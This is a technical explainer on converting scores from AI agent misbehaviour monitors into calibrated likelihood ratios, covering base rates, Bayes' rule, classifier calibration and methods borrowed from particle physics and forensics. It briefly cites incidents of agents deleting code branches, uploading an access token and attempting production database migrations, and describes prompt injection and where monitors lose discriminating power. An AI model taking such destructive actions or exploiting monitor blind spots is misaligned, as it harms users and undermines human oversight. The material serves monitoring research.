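# Turning misbehaviour monitors into calibrated likelihood ratio estimators for rare events

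## Monitors, scores and base rates

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. At each step it reads the record so far and writes either text or a tool call, such as a shell command or an email. The result of each call is added to the record. Agents sometimes do things that nobody asked for. Anthropic's engineering note *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes cases from the company's internal incident log in which agents deleted remote code branches after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's access token to a computing cluster, and attempted migrations against a production database.

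Developers therefore run monitors, systems that read an agent's actions, and sometimes its reasoning, and return a score or a flag for misbehaviour. In *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues write that the safety of advanced AI increasingly depends on oversight through audits before release, monitoring during operation and investigations after incidents.

### What a monitor reads and returns

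In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) define a monitor by three design choices: which part of the record it reads, at which steps it runs, and how it turns the text into a number. The simplest monitor they tested reads only the agent's current message, while others read the whole conversation up to that point. Reading more text does not always make a monitor better. Anthropic's monitor reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but none of the agent's own prose, because a persuasive justification there could sway the monitor's verdict.

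A small trained classifier can produce the score with the least computation. Many of these classifiers are probes, which take as input the monitored model's activations, the internal numerical states it computes while processing text. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind trained to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The simplest kind of probe multiplies the activations at each token (a word or piece of a word) by learned weights, averages the results over the text, and converts the average to a number between 0 and 1 with the logistic function. Training adjusts the weights so that the outputs fit labelled examples as closely as possible. The model computes its activations anyway, so the only extra computation is running the probe.

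A classifier can also work from the text alone. In *AutoMonitor-Bench*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small language model on 153,581 labelled samples to distinguish misbehaviour from benign work. OpenAI's Moderation API, a commercial example, returns a number between 0 and 1 for each of 13 categories of harm. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) uses it to measure harmful text.

Other monitors ask a language model for a one-word verdict and read off how strongly the model leaned towards it. Before producing a token, a language model computes a number, the logit, for every token it could produce. *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026) gives the usual recipe for a model that must answer U for unsafe or S for safe. Take the two logits, ℓ_U and ℓ_S, ignore every other token, and compute

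p(unsafe) = exp(ℓ_U) / (exp(ℓ_U) + exp(ℓ_S)).

The result is a number between 0 and 1 that describes the model's next token. It can be mistaken for the probability that a case is unsafe, but the formula does not guarantee that nine in ten of the cases that score 0.9 are unsafe.

The last common method is to ask a language model for a rating. Pramod and colleagues had their monitors write a few sentences of reasoning and then a suspicion score from 1 to 10. For most models, they sampled five answers and averaged the scores, since a language model can give different ratings to the same text.

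### From score to flag

A monitor's score is the number it assigns to one action or session. To act on scores, a developer usually picks a threshold and flags every score at or above it. OpenAI's Moderation API returns a yes-or-no flag with each score, but OpenAI does not disclose the threshold that connects them. Some monitors produce only the flag. For example, the first stage of Anthropic's pipeline outputs a single yes or no, and a second stage reasons at length about whatever the first stage flagged.

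Two rates describe how accurately a monitor flags misbehaviour. The true positive rate is the fraction of misbehaviour it flags, and the miss rate is the remaining fraction. The false positive rate is the fraction of benign conduct it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both the true positive rate and the false positive rate.

Each rate covers only one kind of conduct, so neither depends on how common misbehaviour is. A developer can measure the first on known misbehaviour and the second on ordinary traffic, whatever the sizes of the two collections. A third quantity, the base rate or prevalence (written π), is the fraction of actions or sessions in a stated population that are misbehaviour. It depends on both the population and the unit. A session may hold dozens of actions, so one bad action in a long session gives a low base rate per action and a much higher one per session. The false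 positive rate is also higher per session. In *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026), a threshold that flagged 5% of benign tool calls put at least one flag in 59% of episodes.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

Someone who receives a flag wants to know how probable it is that the agent really misbehaved. Write M for misbehaviour, B for benign conduct and x for the observation, which may be a flag or a particular score. The probability that an action is misbehaviour and also produces x is π × P(x | M), where P(x | M) means the probability of x given misbehaviour. The same quantity is P(x) × P(M | x). Setting the two equal gives

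P(M | x) = π × P(x | M) / P(x),

and the same steps for benign conduct give

P(B | x) = (1 − π) × P(x | B) / P(x).

Dividing the first by the second cancels P(x), the overall frequency of the observation:

P(M | x) / P(B | x) = π / (1 − π) × P(x | M) / P(x | B).

The left side is the posterior odds, which are the odds of misbehaviour after the observation. The first factor on the right is the prior odds, which come from the base rate alone. The second is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the observation is under misbehaviour than under benign conduct. When the observation is a flag, the likelihood ratio is the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate. The probability of misbehaviour is the posterior odds divided by one plus the posterior odds.

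A hypothetical monitor has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. These rates are plausible, since Anthropic reports a miss rate of 17% and a false positive rate of 0.4% for its own pipeline. A flag from the hypothetical monitor has a likelihood ratio of 0.90 / 0.01 = 90. If one action in 10,000 is misbehaviour, the prior odds are 1 to 9,999 and the posterior odds after a flag are 90 to 9,999, so the probability that a flagged action is misbehaviour is 0.89%.

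Counting gives the same answer. Among a million actions, 100 are misbehaviour, and the monitor flags 90 of them. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 benign actions, or 9,999. A reviewer who opens all 10,089 flags finds 90 real cases.

| Base rate | Likelihood ratio of a flag | Real flags per million actions | False flags per million actions | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 90 | 9,000 | 9,900 | 48% |
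| 1 in 10,000 | 90 | 90 | 9,999 | 0.89% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 90 | 0.9 | 10,000 | 0.009% |

The monitor is the same in every row. At a base rate of 1 in 100, a flag has a roughly even chance of being a real case, which is high enough to justify reviewing it. At one in a million, a reviewer would open about 11,000 flags for each real case.

Catching more of the misbehaviour would barely increase the share of flags that are real. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, catching all of it would raise the likelihood ratio from 90 to 100 and that share from 0.89% to 0.99%. Cutting the false positive rate tenfold instead, to 0.1%, would raise the ratio to 900 and the share to about 8%. For a flag to be as likely real as not at this base rate, the ratio has to reach 9,999. Since the true positive rate cannot exceed one, that requires a false positive rate of about 1 in 10,000 or lower.

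### Axelsson's argument about intrusion detection

The same problem arises in computer security. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied Bayes' rule to systems that scan computer logs for break-ins. The base-rate fallacy is ignoring the base rate when judging what a positive test means.

Axelsson imagined a small installation that writes a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which touches ten records. That makes the base rate 2 in 100,000. Even a detector that catches every intrusion then needs a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. Lowering the detection rate to 70% only reduces that share to 58%. Letting the false alarm rate rise to 1 in 1,000 reduces it to about 2%, even with perfect detection. Axelsson concluded that the ability to suppress false alarms limits such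 a system, rather than the ability to recognise intrusions.

The conclusion also assumes that security staff respond to false alarms much as industrial operators do. Axelsson found no experiments on security staff, and relied instead on research from power stations and other industrial plants, which suggested that most operators stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. Axelsson also reviewed published results for existing detectors. Several had false alarm rates between ten and a thousand times too high for the imagined installation, though the best came close to the target.

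The arithmetic is sound and applies unchanged to AI monitors, but the inputs are less certain. Axelsson called the base rate a subjective assumption that needed measurement, and acknowledged treating ten log records as one event for convenience. Anyone who applies the argument to AI agents faces the same two problems. Pramod and colleagues accept the argument's premise for deployed agents. They assume misuse is rare and expect most flags to come from benign conduct.

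Axelsson's calculation also treats every alarm alike, which discards the information in the monitor's score. If the invented monitor gives its highest possible score to 30% of misbehaviour but only 1 in 10,000 benign actions, that score has a likelihood ratio of 0.30 / 0.0001 = 3,000. The flags with lower scores cover the remaining 60% of misbehaviour and 0.99% of benign actions, a ratio of about 61. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, a top-scoring action is misbehaviour with probability 23%, and any other flagged action with probability 0.6%. The single ratio of 90 averages these two groups, so a reviewer with time for only a few hundred cases can't use it to tell which flags are more likely to be misbehaviour.

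This works only if the scores spread out at the top. A 1-to-10 rating has few distinct values, and some monitors give their highest value to much benign conduct. Pramod and colleagues found an extreme case with prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions for the agent in material such as an email or a web page. One monitor, which rated the intent of the whole conversation, had no threshold with a false positive rate below 63%. In the benign examples in that test, the agent had met malicious instructions and ignored them. If 63% of benign cases get the top score, the likelihood ratio for that score cannot exceed 1 / 0.63, or about 1.6, which is almost no evidence. A version of the same monitor that rated only the agent's current action separated the cases almost perfectly.

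### Calibrated probabilities and calibrated likelihood ratios

If a monitor is calibrated on a particular population, about 99 in 100 of the cases it scores 0.99 are misbehaviour. The score can then be read as a posterior probability without applying Bayes' rule, but it depends on that population's base rate.

Researchers build and test monitors on datasets that contain far more misbehaviour than any real deployment. AutoMonitor-Bench has 1,505 cases of misbehaviour and 1,505 benign ones, a base rate of one half. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, consider the realistic situation in which a developer has thousands of negatives (examples labelled benign) and only a few positives (examples labelled misbehaviour). In one experiment, on spam detection, they trained probes on 1,750 negatives and as few as one to ten positives.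 They weighted the examples for their linear probes so that each class counted equally in total, and they tested every probe on an even split. This was a reasonable way to compare how well probes separate the classes, but the weighting also pushes the linear probes' outputs towards what would be right if half of all cases were positive.

Suppose a monitor is perfectly calibrated on data split evenly between misbehaviour and benign actions, and it returns 0.99 for some action. The prior odds were 1 to 1 and the posterior odds are 99 to 1, so the likelihood ratio is 99. Where one action in 10,000 is misbehaviour, the same likelihood ratio gives a probability of just under 1%. The monitor's score of 0.99 is then about a hundred times too high, solely because the base rate is different.

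A likelihood ratio has no base rate in it. van Leeuwen and Brümmer (2013), in *The distribution of calibrated likelihood-ratios in speaker recognition*, spell out what calibration means for such a number. Their field asks whether two recordings come from the same speaker, and their condition, put in terms of monitors, is that a stated ratio r must satisfy

P(r | M) = r × P(r | B).

For a monitor's likelihood ratio of 90 to be calibrated, the monitor must output that value 90 times as often under misbehaviour as under benign conduct. This condition does not depend on the base rate π, which enters later through the prior odds, so one calibrated ratio can be used with many different base rates and thresholds.

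Medicine has long relied on this separation. *Likelihood ratios*, a tutorial for clinicians, describes the components of the ratio as "immune to the prevalence". An AI-assisted heart test in *AI-Assisted ECG diagnostics* (2026) detects 79% of atrial fibrillation and wrongly flags 20.5% of healthy people, a ratio of about 3.9. In a study population where 8.4% have the condition, 26% of positive results are correct. Where only 1% have it, the same ratio means that under 4% are correct. This immunity covers only changes in prevalence. If a new deployment brings subtler misbehaviour, or benign work that the monitor is more likely to flag, the true and false positive rates change, and so does the ratio.

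Likelihood ratios are practical for AI monitors because developers rarely know the base rate, which can change with every new model, product or group of users. A probability that incorporates a base rate becomes outdated when that rate changes. With a ratio, a developer can measure the monitor once, apply whatever base rate seems defensible for a given deployment, and see how much the conclusion depends on that choice. But a ratio can't show how likely misbehaviour is without a base rate. If a score is 90 times more probable under misbehaviour than under normal behaviour, and the base rate is 1 in 10,000, the probability that the agent misbehaved is still only about 0.9%.

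The question is whether developers can turn monitor scores into calibrated likelihood ratios when misbehaviour is very rare, and what they have to assume to do it. One way is to train a classifier on labelled examples and convert its output into a ratio. Labelled examples were plentiful in speaker recognition, where van Leeuwen and Brümmer evaluated their calibration on about ten million labelled trials. A developer of AI agents can collect benign actions in comparable numbers, but may have only a handful of confirmed cases of misbehaviour to estimate the ratio's numerator.

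## How a classifier's output becomes a likelihood ratio

A developer with labelled examples can train a classifier and convert its output into a likelihood ratio with one division. If the classifier is imperfect, a more cautious method is to use its output only to sort actions, then compare how often each score occurs among positives and negatives. Both methods estimate the likelihood ratio, and a theorem that Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson published in 1933 explains why that is the right quantity to estimate.

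### The Neyman–Pearson lemma

Suppose a developer accepts false alarms on 1 in 1,000 benign actions and wants to catch as much misbehaviour as possible within that limit. Let x be everything the monitor reads about an action, and let r(x) = P(x | M) / P(x | B) be its likelihood ratio. Neyman and Pearson proved that no rule within the limit catches more misbehaviour than flagging every action whose ratio is above a constant k, with k chosen so that the false positive rate is 1 in 1,000.

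Flagging x adds P(x | B) to the false positive rate and P(x | M) to the true positive rate, so r(x) is the true positive rate gained per unit of false positive rate. The proof compares the ratio rule with any other rule that has no more false positives. Any x that only the ratio rule flags has a ratio of at least k, and any x that only the other rule flags has a ratio of at most k. Switching to the ratio rule therefore increases the true positive rate by at least k times the false positive rate it adds, minus at most k times the false positive rate it removes. The switch adds at least as much false positive rate as it removes, so the true positive rate can't fall.

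The lemma compares two fully specified distributions. Misbehaviour covers many different acts, so P(x | M) must be defined for a particular mix of them, and a different mix would give a different ratio and a different best rule.

Bayes' rule uses the same ratio, so a developer who knows r(x) can both review actions in the best order and multiply the prior odds by r(x) to get the posterior odds. But nobody can write down the probability that a misbehaving agent would produce one particular transcript. A classifier can estimate the ratio without estimating either of the two probabilities in it.

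### From log loss to a ratio

Most classifiers that output a number between 0 and 1 learn by minimising log loss. If the output is f(x), the penalty is −log f(x) on a positive and −log(1 − f(x)) on a negative, so a confident wrong answer costs a lot. Let q be the fraction of training examples that are positive. A particular x then contributes this much to the expected loss:

−q P(x | M) log f(x) − (1 − q) P(x | B) log(1 − f(x)).

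A flexible enough classifier can set f(x) separately for every x, so it minimises each contribution on its own. Setting the derivative with respect to f(x) to zero gives

q P(x | M) / f(x) = (1 − q) P(x | B) / (1 − f(x)),

which rearranges to

f(x) / (1 − f(x)) = q / (1 − q) × r(x).

By Bayes' rule, the classifier's odds equal the likelihood ratio times the training odds q / (1 − q), where q is the training set's share of positives. Dividing the classifier's odds by the training odds therefore gives the likelihood ratio. *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* (Dax, Heimel and Louppe, 2026) derives the balanced case, where q is one half and the classifier's odds already equal the likelihood ratio. Physicists often call this use of a classifier the likelihood-ratio trick.

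If the training data has one positive for every nine negatives, the training odds are 1/9, so the developer multiplies the classifier's odds by 9 to get the likelihood ratio. An output of 0.5 means a ratio of 9, and an output of 0.9 means a ratio of 81. On a log scale, the correction adds log 9, or about 2.2, to the classifier's log odds. *Simulation-Based Inference and Unbinned Asimov Construction with Hybrid Neural Density Estimation* (Coelho Lopes de Sá and Sandesara, 2026) attaches the same condition to unbalanced training data.

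Developers of monitors will often need this correction. Tyagi and Heimersheim found that, with one to ten positives, probes trained on many negatives did better on average than probes trained on equal numbers of each. But the correction depends on the weights given to the examples as well as their counts. They gave both classes equal total weight when training their linear probes, so those probes need no correction. With ten positives and 1,750 negatives, dividing by the ratio of raw counts would make every likelihood ratio 175 times too large.

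The derivation assumes unlimited data and a classifier that reaches the minimum loss. *A scaled Bregman theorem with applications* (Nock, Menon and Ong, 2016) gives some reassurance for classifiers that do not reach it. It proves that minimising a suitable loss for class probabilities also minimises a measure of distance between the estimated and true ratios, averaged over cases.

That average can hide large errors in outputs close to 1, where estimating the probability of rare misbehaviour requires accuracy. Suppose the correct output for some action, under balanced training, is 0.9999 and the classifier returns 0.999. The expected loss on that action rises by only about 0.0007, compared with a loss of 0.69 for always answering 0.5, so training does almost nothing to correct the error. But the likelihood ratio falls from 9,999 to 999. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, this lowers the estimated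 probability of misbehaviour from 50% to 9%.

### Recovering the ratio from the scores

Cranmer, Pavez and Louppe (2016), in *Approximating Likelihood Ratios with Calibrated Discriminative Classifiers*, showed that the classifier's odds don't have to be right. Let s(x) be any score that rises strictly with the true ratio. Their theorem is that

r(x) = P(s(x) | M) / P(s(x) | B).

The left side of the equation contains probabilities of whole transcripts, while the right side contains two distributions of a single number, the classifier's score. A developer can estimate these distributions by scoring some positive and negative transcripts and plotting a histogram for each group.

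The proof is short when the number of possible actions is finite. Since the score rises strictly with the ratio, all actions that share a score u also share one ratio, ρ, and each satisfies P(x | M) = ρ × P(x | B). Adding these equations gives P(u | M) = ρ × P(u | B), so the score has the same ratio as every action that received it. For continuous data, Cranmer and colleagues replace the sum with an integral over the surface where the score equals u. This introduces a factor for how quickly the score changes near each point, but the factor is the same under both hypotheses and cancels.

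The scale of the score therefore doesn't matter. A logit, a probability and a rating from 0 to 100 are equally good if they rank actions by their true likelihood ratios. *Calculating LRs for presence of body fluids from mRNA assay data* (2022), a forensic science paper, illustrates a score that separates two hypotheses but would be misleading if read as a ratio. In its example, a score of 10 has a true ratio of 1, so it favours neither hypothesis, and a score of 0.1 has a true ratio of 0.01.

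The choice of loss also matters less. Squared error has the same optimum as log loss, and the optimum under several other common losses is also monotonic in the likelihood ratio. Cranmer and colleagues exclude classifiers with discrete outputs that minimise the zero-one loss, which counts mistakes. Such a classifier only labels each action, so it can't rank actions that share a label.

### A score of 4 and a score above 4

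Suppose a monitor's scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on benign actions, and one with mean 3 and standard deviation 1 on misbehaviour. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio at a score s is then

−(s − 3)²/2 + s²/2 = 3s − 4.5.

The squared terms cancel because the two spreads are equal, so each extra point of score multiplies the ratio by e³, or about 20. A score of 1.5 is neutral, with a ratio of 1. A score of exactly 4 has a log ratio of 7.5 and a ratio of about 1,800.

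If the developer flags every score above 4, the flag has a different ratio.

| Observation | Under misbehaviour | Under benign conduct | Likelihood ratio | Probability of misbehaviour at a base rate of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score exactly 4 | density 0.242 | density 0.000134 | 1,808 | 15% |
| Score from 4 to 4.5 | 9.2% | 0.0028% | 3,250 | 25% |
| Score above 4 | 15.9% | 0.0032% | 5,010 | 33% |
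| Score below 4 | 84.1% | 99.997% | 0.84 | 0.008% |

The flag's likelihood ratio of 5,010 is an average over all scores of 4 or more, including a score of 5, whose ratio is about 36,000. A score of exactly 4 is the weakest evidence in that group, so a reviewer who gave it the flag's ratio would overstate the evidence almost threefold. Only a score of about 4.34 has a ratio of 5,010. A reviewer who knows only that the monitor raised a flag should use 5,010, and one who can see the score should use the ratio for that score.

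Habibzadeh and Habibzadeh (2019), in *The likelihood ratio and its graphical representation*, trace a long-standing confusion in medical papers between the likelihood ratio for an exact score and the ratio for a flag, meaning any score at or above a threshold. They show the difference on the ROC curve, which plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves. The ratio for an exact score is the slope of the curve at that point, while the ratio for a flag is the slope of a straight line from the origin to the same point. In their example, a fasting blood sugar of exactly 98 mg/dL has a ratio of 2.68 for diabetes, and a result of 98 or more has a ratio of 12. If 10% of the people tested have diabetes, the probability of diabetes is 57% given a flag and 23% given a reading of exactly 98.

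Habibzadeh and Habibzadeh point out that estimating the slope of the ROC curve at a single point requires a large database, whereas the likelihood ratio of a flag requires only two proportions. Bands of scores are a compromise between the two. *On the information hidden in a classifier distribution* gives the likelihood ratio for a band as the difference in true positive rate between its two ends divided by the difference in false positive rate. A developer with few positives may have to use wide bands.

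### What a poor score loses

Cranmer and colleagues split the work into learning a score and calibrating it, which means estimating the score's distribution under each hypothesis with histograms or other methods. Even if a classifier learned poorly, its scores can still be calibrated well. Inferences from them remain valid but have less power, meaning that they detect less at any given false positive rate. Cranmer and colleagues credit this point to the statistician Radford Neal, and Dax and colleagues repeat it for ratios that approximate the truth poorly.

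A likelihood ratio can be calibrated and still lose useful information if the monitor's score doesn't separate different kinds of action. Suppose a monitor gives the same score to two kinds. Secretly copying an access token accounts for 10% of misbehaviour and 0.01% of benign conduct, a ratio of 1,000. Deleting a directory accounts for 10% of misbehaviour and 1% of benign conduct, a ratio of 10. The shared score therefore occurs in 20% of misbehaviour and 1.01% of benign conduct, a ratio of about 20. This ratio is calibrated because the score is about 20 times as frequent under misbehaviour, but it is about 50 times too low for token copying and twice too high for directory deletion. Reviewers also can't use the score to select only the token copying cases, which would have caught 10% of misbehaviour at a false positive rate of 0.01%.

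In general, the likelihood ratio of a score equals the average of the true ratios of the benign actions that receive it. Calibration can recover only that average, so it can't distinguish actions that share a score but have different true ratios. Cranmer and colleagues warn about this problem for classifiers built from decision trees, whose outputs change in steps and so give many different cases the same value.

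The proof still holds if the score doesn't always rise with the ratio, as long as each score corresponds to a single true ratio. Flagging the right actions then requires a threshold on the converted ratio instead of the raw score. In practice, though, an apparent reversal may come from the calibration method. If misbehaviour scores in the example above had a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1, the log ratio would have a squared term and would rise as the score fell below −1. A score of −5, which ought to be very reassuring, would have a ratio of 45 in favour of misbehaviour. *Calculation of forensic likelihood ratios* (2016) compares several conversion methods with true ratios in a simulated population. It finds such reversals when normal distributions with separate spreads are fitted to the scores, and recommends methods that keep the ratio rising with the score.

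Cranmer and colleagues tested their split on artificial data with known likelihoods. In one test, they estimated the share of a rare component in a mixture, where the true share was 5%. Across 1,000 simulated datasets, the calibrated ratios gave unbiased estimates with essentially the same spread as the exact likelihood. In another test, with five-dimensional data, they compared a poorly trained but well-calibrated classifier with better ones. They reweighted samples from one hypothesis by the estimated ratio and trained a new classifier to distinguish them from samples of the other hypothesis. If the ratio were correct for every case, the two sets would match. The new classifier found differences for the poorly trained classifier, because calibration had made its ratio correct for the score but not for each individual case.

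### Particle physics

The method was developed for particle physics, where researchers look for rare events (the signal) among a far larger number of ordinary ones (the background). Simulators of the Large Hadron Collider combine quantum field theory with a detailed model of the detector. Physicists can run them with or without a hypothesised particle to get samples from both hypotheses. But the simulators only generate detector readings, and nobody can compute the probability of a given reading under either hypothesis. Inference under these conditions is called likelihood-free or simulation-based.

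In hundreds of earlier searches, physicists trained a classifier to separate signal from background, then treated its output as a measurement and used simulated events to fill a histogram for each hypothesis. *An implementation of neural simulation-based inference for parameter estimation in ATLAS* (ATLAS Collaboration, 2024) explains that this cautious method is appealing because a badly trained classifier makes the analysis less sensitive but doesn't bias the result. If physicists instead use the classifier's odds directly as likelihood ratios, its errors enter the result.

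The collaboration, which runs one of the collider's detectors, still took the direct route because it judged accurate, continuous calibration too difficult in practice. It averaged ensembles of 500 networks, each trained on a resampled copy of the data with the two classes weighted equally. Training took about 4,000 hours of GPU time. In *Measurement of off-shell Higgs boson production* (2024), the collaboration used this method to reanalyse an existing dataset for Higgs bosons produced far from their usual mass, and raised the expected significance from 0.5 to 1.3 standard deviations.

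Monitors would probably gain less from the direct route than the Higgs measurement did. In that measurement, signal and background interfere, so the best way to separate them changes with the signal's strength, and no single score works for every strength. The collaboration notes that without interference, one score that rises with the ratio is enough. Misbehaviour and benign conduct mix without interference, so the cautious route loses nothing in principle if the score is good. However, AI developers have no simulator that produces realistic misbehaviour on demand, so positive examples are scarce for either route.

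### Applying the method to monitors

A probe trained with log loss on labelled texts permits both routes. The developer knows the training mix, so dividing the probe's odds by the training odds gives a direct estimate of the ratio, which calibration can then correct. Further processing of the probe's output can rule out the direct route. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026), a text chunk's score is the highest logit of any token in it, and a record's score is the highest chunk score after subtracting a reference threshold. Long records have more chances to reach a high maximum, so the maximum would not be the log odds for the record even if every token's logit were exactly right for that token. The ratio therefore has to be estimated from the distribution of the final scores.

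Nobody trained a language model prompted for a one-word verdict on a labelled collection of agent actions with a known share of positives. Its odds of "unsafe" over "safe" resemble a classifier's odds, but without known training odds to divide by, they can't be converted to a likelihood ratio in the same way. There is also no reason to expect them to be proportional to the ratio, so the only option is to calibrate the scores.

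Research suggests that a prompted model's odds depend on more than the evidence. *How Confident Is the First Token?* (2026) finds that a model's prior preference for certain labels affects its confidence. Adjusting for this preference improved calibration on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model. Some models also prefer answer A to answer B whatever the letters stand for, so *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) randomises which letter means "true". Randomising is sensible for comparing models, but a monitor should keep the letters fixed. A constant preference shifts every logit difference by the same amount, which calibration corrects, while random assignment adds noise that makes strong cases harder to distinguish from weak ones.

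A developer could estimate the missing factor from benign traffic alone by rescaling the odds until they average 1 over benign actions, as the true ratio must. Coelho Lopes de Sá and Sandesara use this kind of normalisation and caution that it doesn't repair local errors in the classifier. It is also hard to carry out, because rare benign actions can contribute much of the average. In the two-Gaussian example, half of the average comes from benign scores above 3, which occur about once in 740 benign actions.

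Calibration can't help much if the scores rank cases poorly. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) had a language model judge which of two answers, A or B, was better in 490 pairs. When the token probability for A fell in the bins centred near 0.03, 0.31, 0.50 and 0.69, A won 31%, 57%, 38% and 36% of the time. Some of this rise and fall may be chance, since the pairs were spread over several bins, and the task was not misbehaviour detection. Probabilities that the model stated in words had a lower mean error (0.12 against 0.27) and tracked the outcomes more closely. A developer should therefore compare several ways of getting a score from the same model before calibrating one.

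Whatever the format, the developer should keep as much of the information in the score as possible. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) adds up the probabilities of all tokens that express "yes" and compares the total with the total for "no", because a single sampled verdict discards most of the ranking information. A monitor that returns only a verdict has two likelihood ratios, one for each answer, while a monitor that returns a rating has one for each value. The likelihood ratio for a rating of 8, for example, is the share of misbehaviour rated 8 divided by the share of benign conduct rated 8. The ratings from 0 to 100 in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* allow finer distinctions than a scale from 1 to 10, if the model uses the values in between.

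Each prompt also needs its own calibration, because changing the prompt can change both the true and false positive rates that make up the likelihood ratio, even when the model stays the same. Yang and colleagues found that asking monitors to give evidence for their verdicts made them miss fewer safety and permission violations but sharply increased false alarms.

When positives are scarce, prompted monitors have the advantage of needing none for training. A developer with ten confirmed cases of misbehaviour can use all ten to calibrate the monitor. A trained classifier usually gives its training examples more extreme scores than new ones, so the developer would have to divide the ten cases between training and calibration.

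## Calibrating the ratio and checking it

Calibration takes a list of scores, each labelled as misbehaviour or benign, and produces a function that turns any new score into a likelihood ratio. The labelled actions must not have been used to train the monitor, and testing the function requires another set of actions used in neither training nor calibration. The data also has to be split by group rather than by individual action. *Forensic Activity Classification Using Digital Traces from iPhones* (2025) puts all of each person's data on one side of the split, so that no one appears in both training and validation. For agents, the equivalent is to keep all the actions from one session, or all the variants of one attack, together.

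### Densities for each class

The most direct method estimates the numerator and denominator of the ratio separately. With a histogram, the developer cuts the score range into bins, then divides the share of all positives that fall in each bin by the share of all negatives that do. Every score in a bin gets the same ratio, so the method assumes that the true ratio varies little within a bin. The estimate fails where a bin is nearly empty. It is infinite if the bin has positives but no negatives, and zero if it has negatives but no positives. The estimates also depend on where the bin edges fall, and Cranmer and colleagues traced some of the noise in theirs to shifts in the bins.

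Kernel density estimation replaces the bins with a small bell curve centred on each calibration score. The estimated density for a class with n scores s₁ … sₙ is

f(s) = (1/n) Σ φ_b(s − sᵢ),

where φ_b is a normal density with standard deviation b, called the bandwidth. The developer computes f for positives and for negatives and divides one by the other. The output is smooth, and the assumption is that the true densities are smooth on the scale of b.

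*Calculation of forensic likelihood ratios* shows how the bandwidth affects the ratio. Its scores compare a trace from a crime scene with material from a suspect, so pairs from the same source are the positives. A bandwidth of 0.2, chosen by eye, worked well. At 0.02 the ratio fluctuated sharply with small changes in score, and at 2 it stayed close to 1 over a broad range of scores.

Even with the good bandwidth, the ratio rose with the score only up to a little above 2 and then dropped steeply. The highest same-source score in the calibration data was 2.15. Above a class's highest-scoring example, its estimated density is just the tail of one bell curve, so the ratio depends on which class the highest-scoring example overall came from. The monitor's highest scores get ratios near zero if that example was benign, while the ratio grows without limit if it was misbehaviour.

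### Logistic calibration

Logistic calibration, which machine learning researchers call Platt scaling, fits a straight line to the logarithm of the ratio:

log r = α + βs.

The developer chooses α and β to minimise log loss on the labelled scores, giving positives and negatives equal total weight. If every example has the same weight, the fitted line gives posterior log odds, and the developer must subtract the calibration set's log odds. The iPhone study does this using the counts in its training set. *Fusing Stylometric and Embedding Systems to Estimate Authorship Likelihood Ratios in Japanese* (2026) describes the method as a shift and a scale that preserve the order of the scores, which is true if β is positive.

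The line is exactly right when both classes have normally distributed scores with equal spread. In the earlier example, with means of 0 and 3 and a standard deviation of 1, the log ratio was 3s − 4.5, so α is −4.5 and β is 3. van Leeuwen and Brümmer derive these values without any iterative fitting. If m_M and m_B are the mean scores of positives and negatives and v is their shared variance, then

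β = (m_M − m_B) / v and α = −β (m_M + m_B) / 2.

Their shortcut matched logistic calibration almost exactly on speaker recognition data, but they don't recommend it for scores that are far from normally distributed. Logistic calibration handles such scores better, though it still fits a straight line to a relationship that may be curved. The middle of the score range, where most of the data lie, largely determines the line, which continues at the same slope past the last example. At the high scores used to detect rare misbehaviour, the ratio may be entirely extrapolated.

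If a monitor outputs a probability p, p should be converted to log odds before fitting. Otherwise the log ratio can never exceed α + β, and outputs of 0.99 and 0.9999 get almost the same ratio even though their odds differ by a factor of about 100.

### Isotonic regression

Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower ratio. The usual way to compute it is the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm. The developer sorts the calibration cases by score and writes 1 for each positive and 0 for each negative. Wherever a value is larger than the one after it, the algorithm replaces both with their average, and it goes on merging neighbours until the sequence never falls. *Calculation of forensic likelihood ratios* gives an example with seven cases:

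| Step | Lowest score | | | | | | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| First merge | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Result | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1 | 1 |

The results are probabilities for this mix of four positives and three negatives, so dividing their odds by 4/3 gives the ratios. The middle group has odds of 2 and a ratio of 1.5. Counting gives the same answer, since the group holds half of the positives and a third of the negatives. The method amounts to a histogram whose bin edges come from the data. A new score gets the ratio of the nearest calibration score, or a value interpolated between the ratios of its two neighbours.

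The algorithm gives the two lowest scores a ratio of zero and the two highest an infinite one. An infinite ratio makes misbehaviour certain at any base rate, but here it is based on only two examples. The top ratio is infinite whenever the highest calibration score belongs to a positive, which is common with a good monitor, so a developer has to shrink or cap the extreme ratios before using them. Between the extremes, the ratio stays flat over some ranges of scores and jumps at other points. Some forensic scientists therefore use the algorithm only to measure a system's performance and calculate the ratios for actual cases with other methods.

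### A test against known ratios

With real data nobody knows the true ratio, so the simulation in *Calculation of forensic likelihood ratios* specified the population in advance. It calibrated each method on 3,000 same-source and 148,500 different-source scores, compared the results with the true ratios for 82 test pairs, and repeated this for 100 samples.

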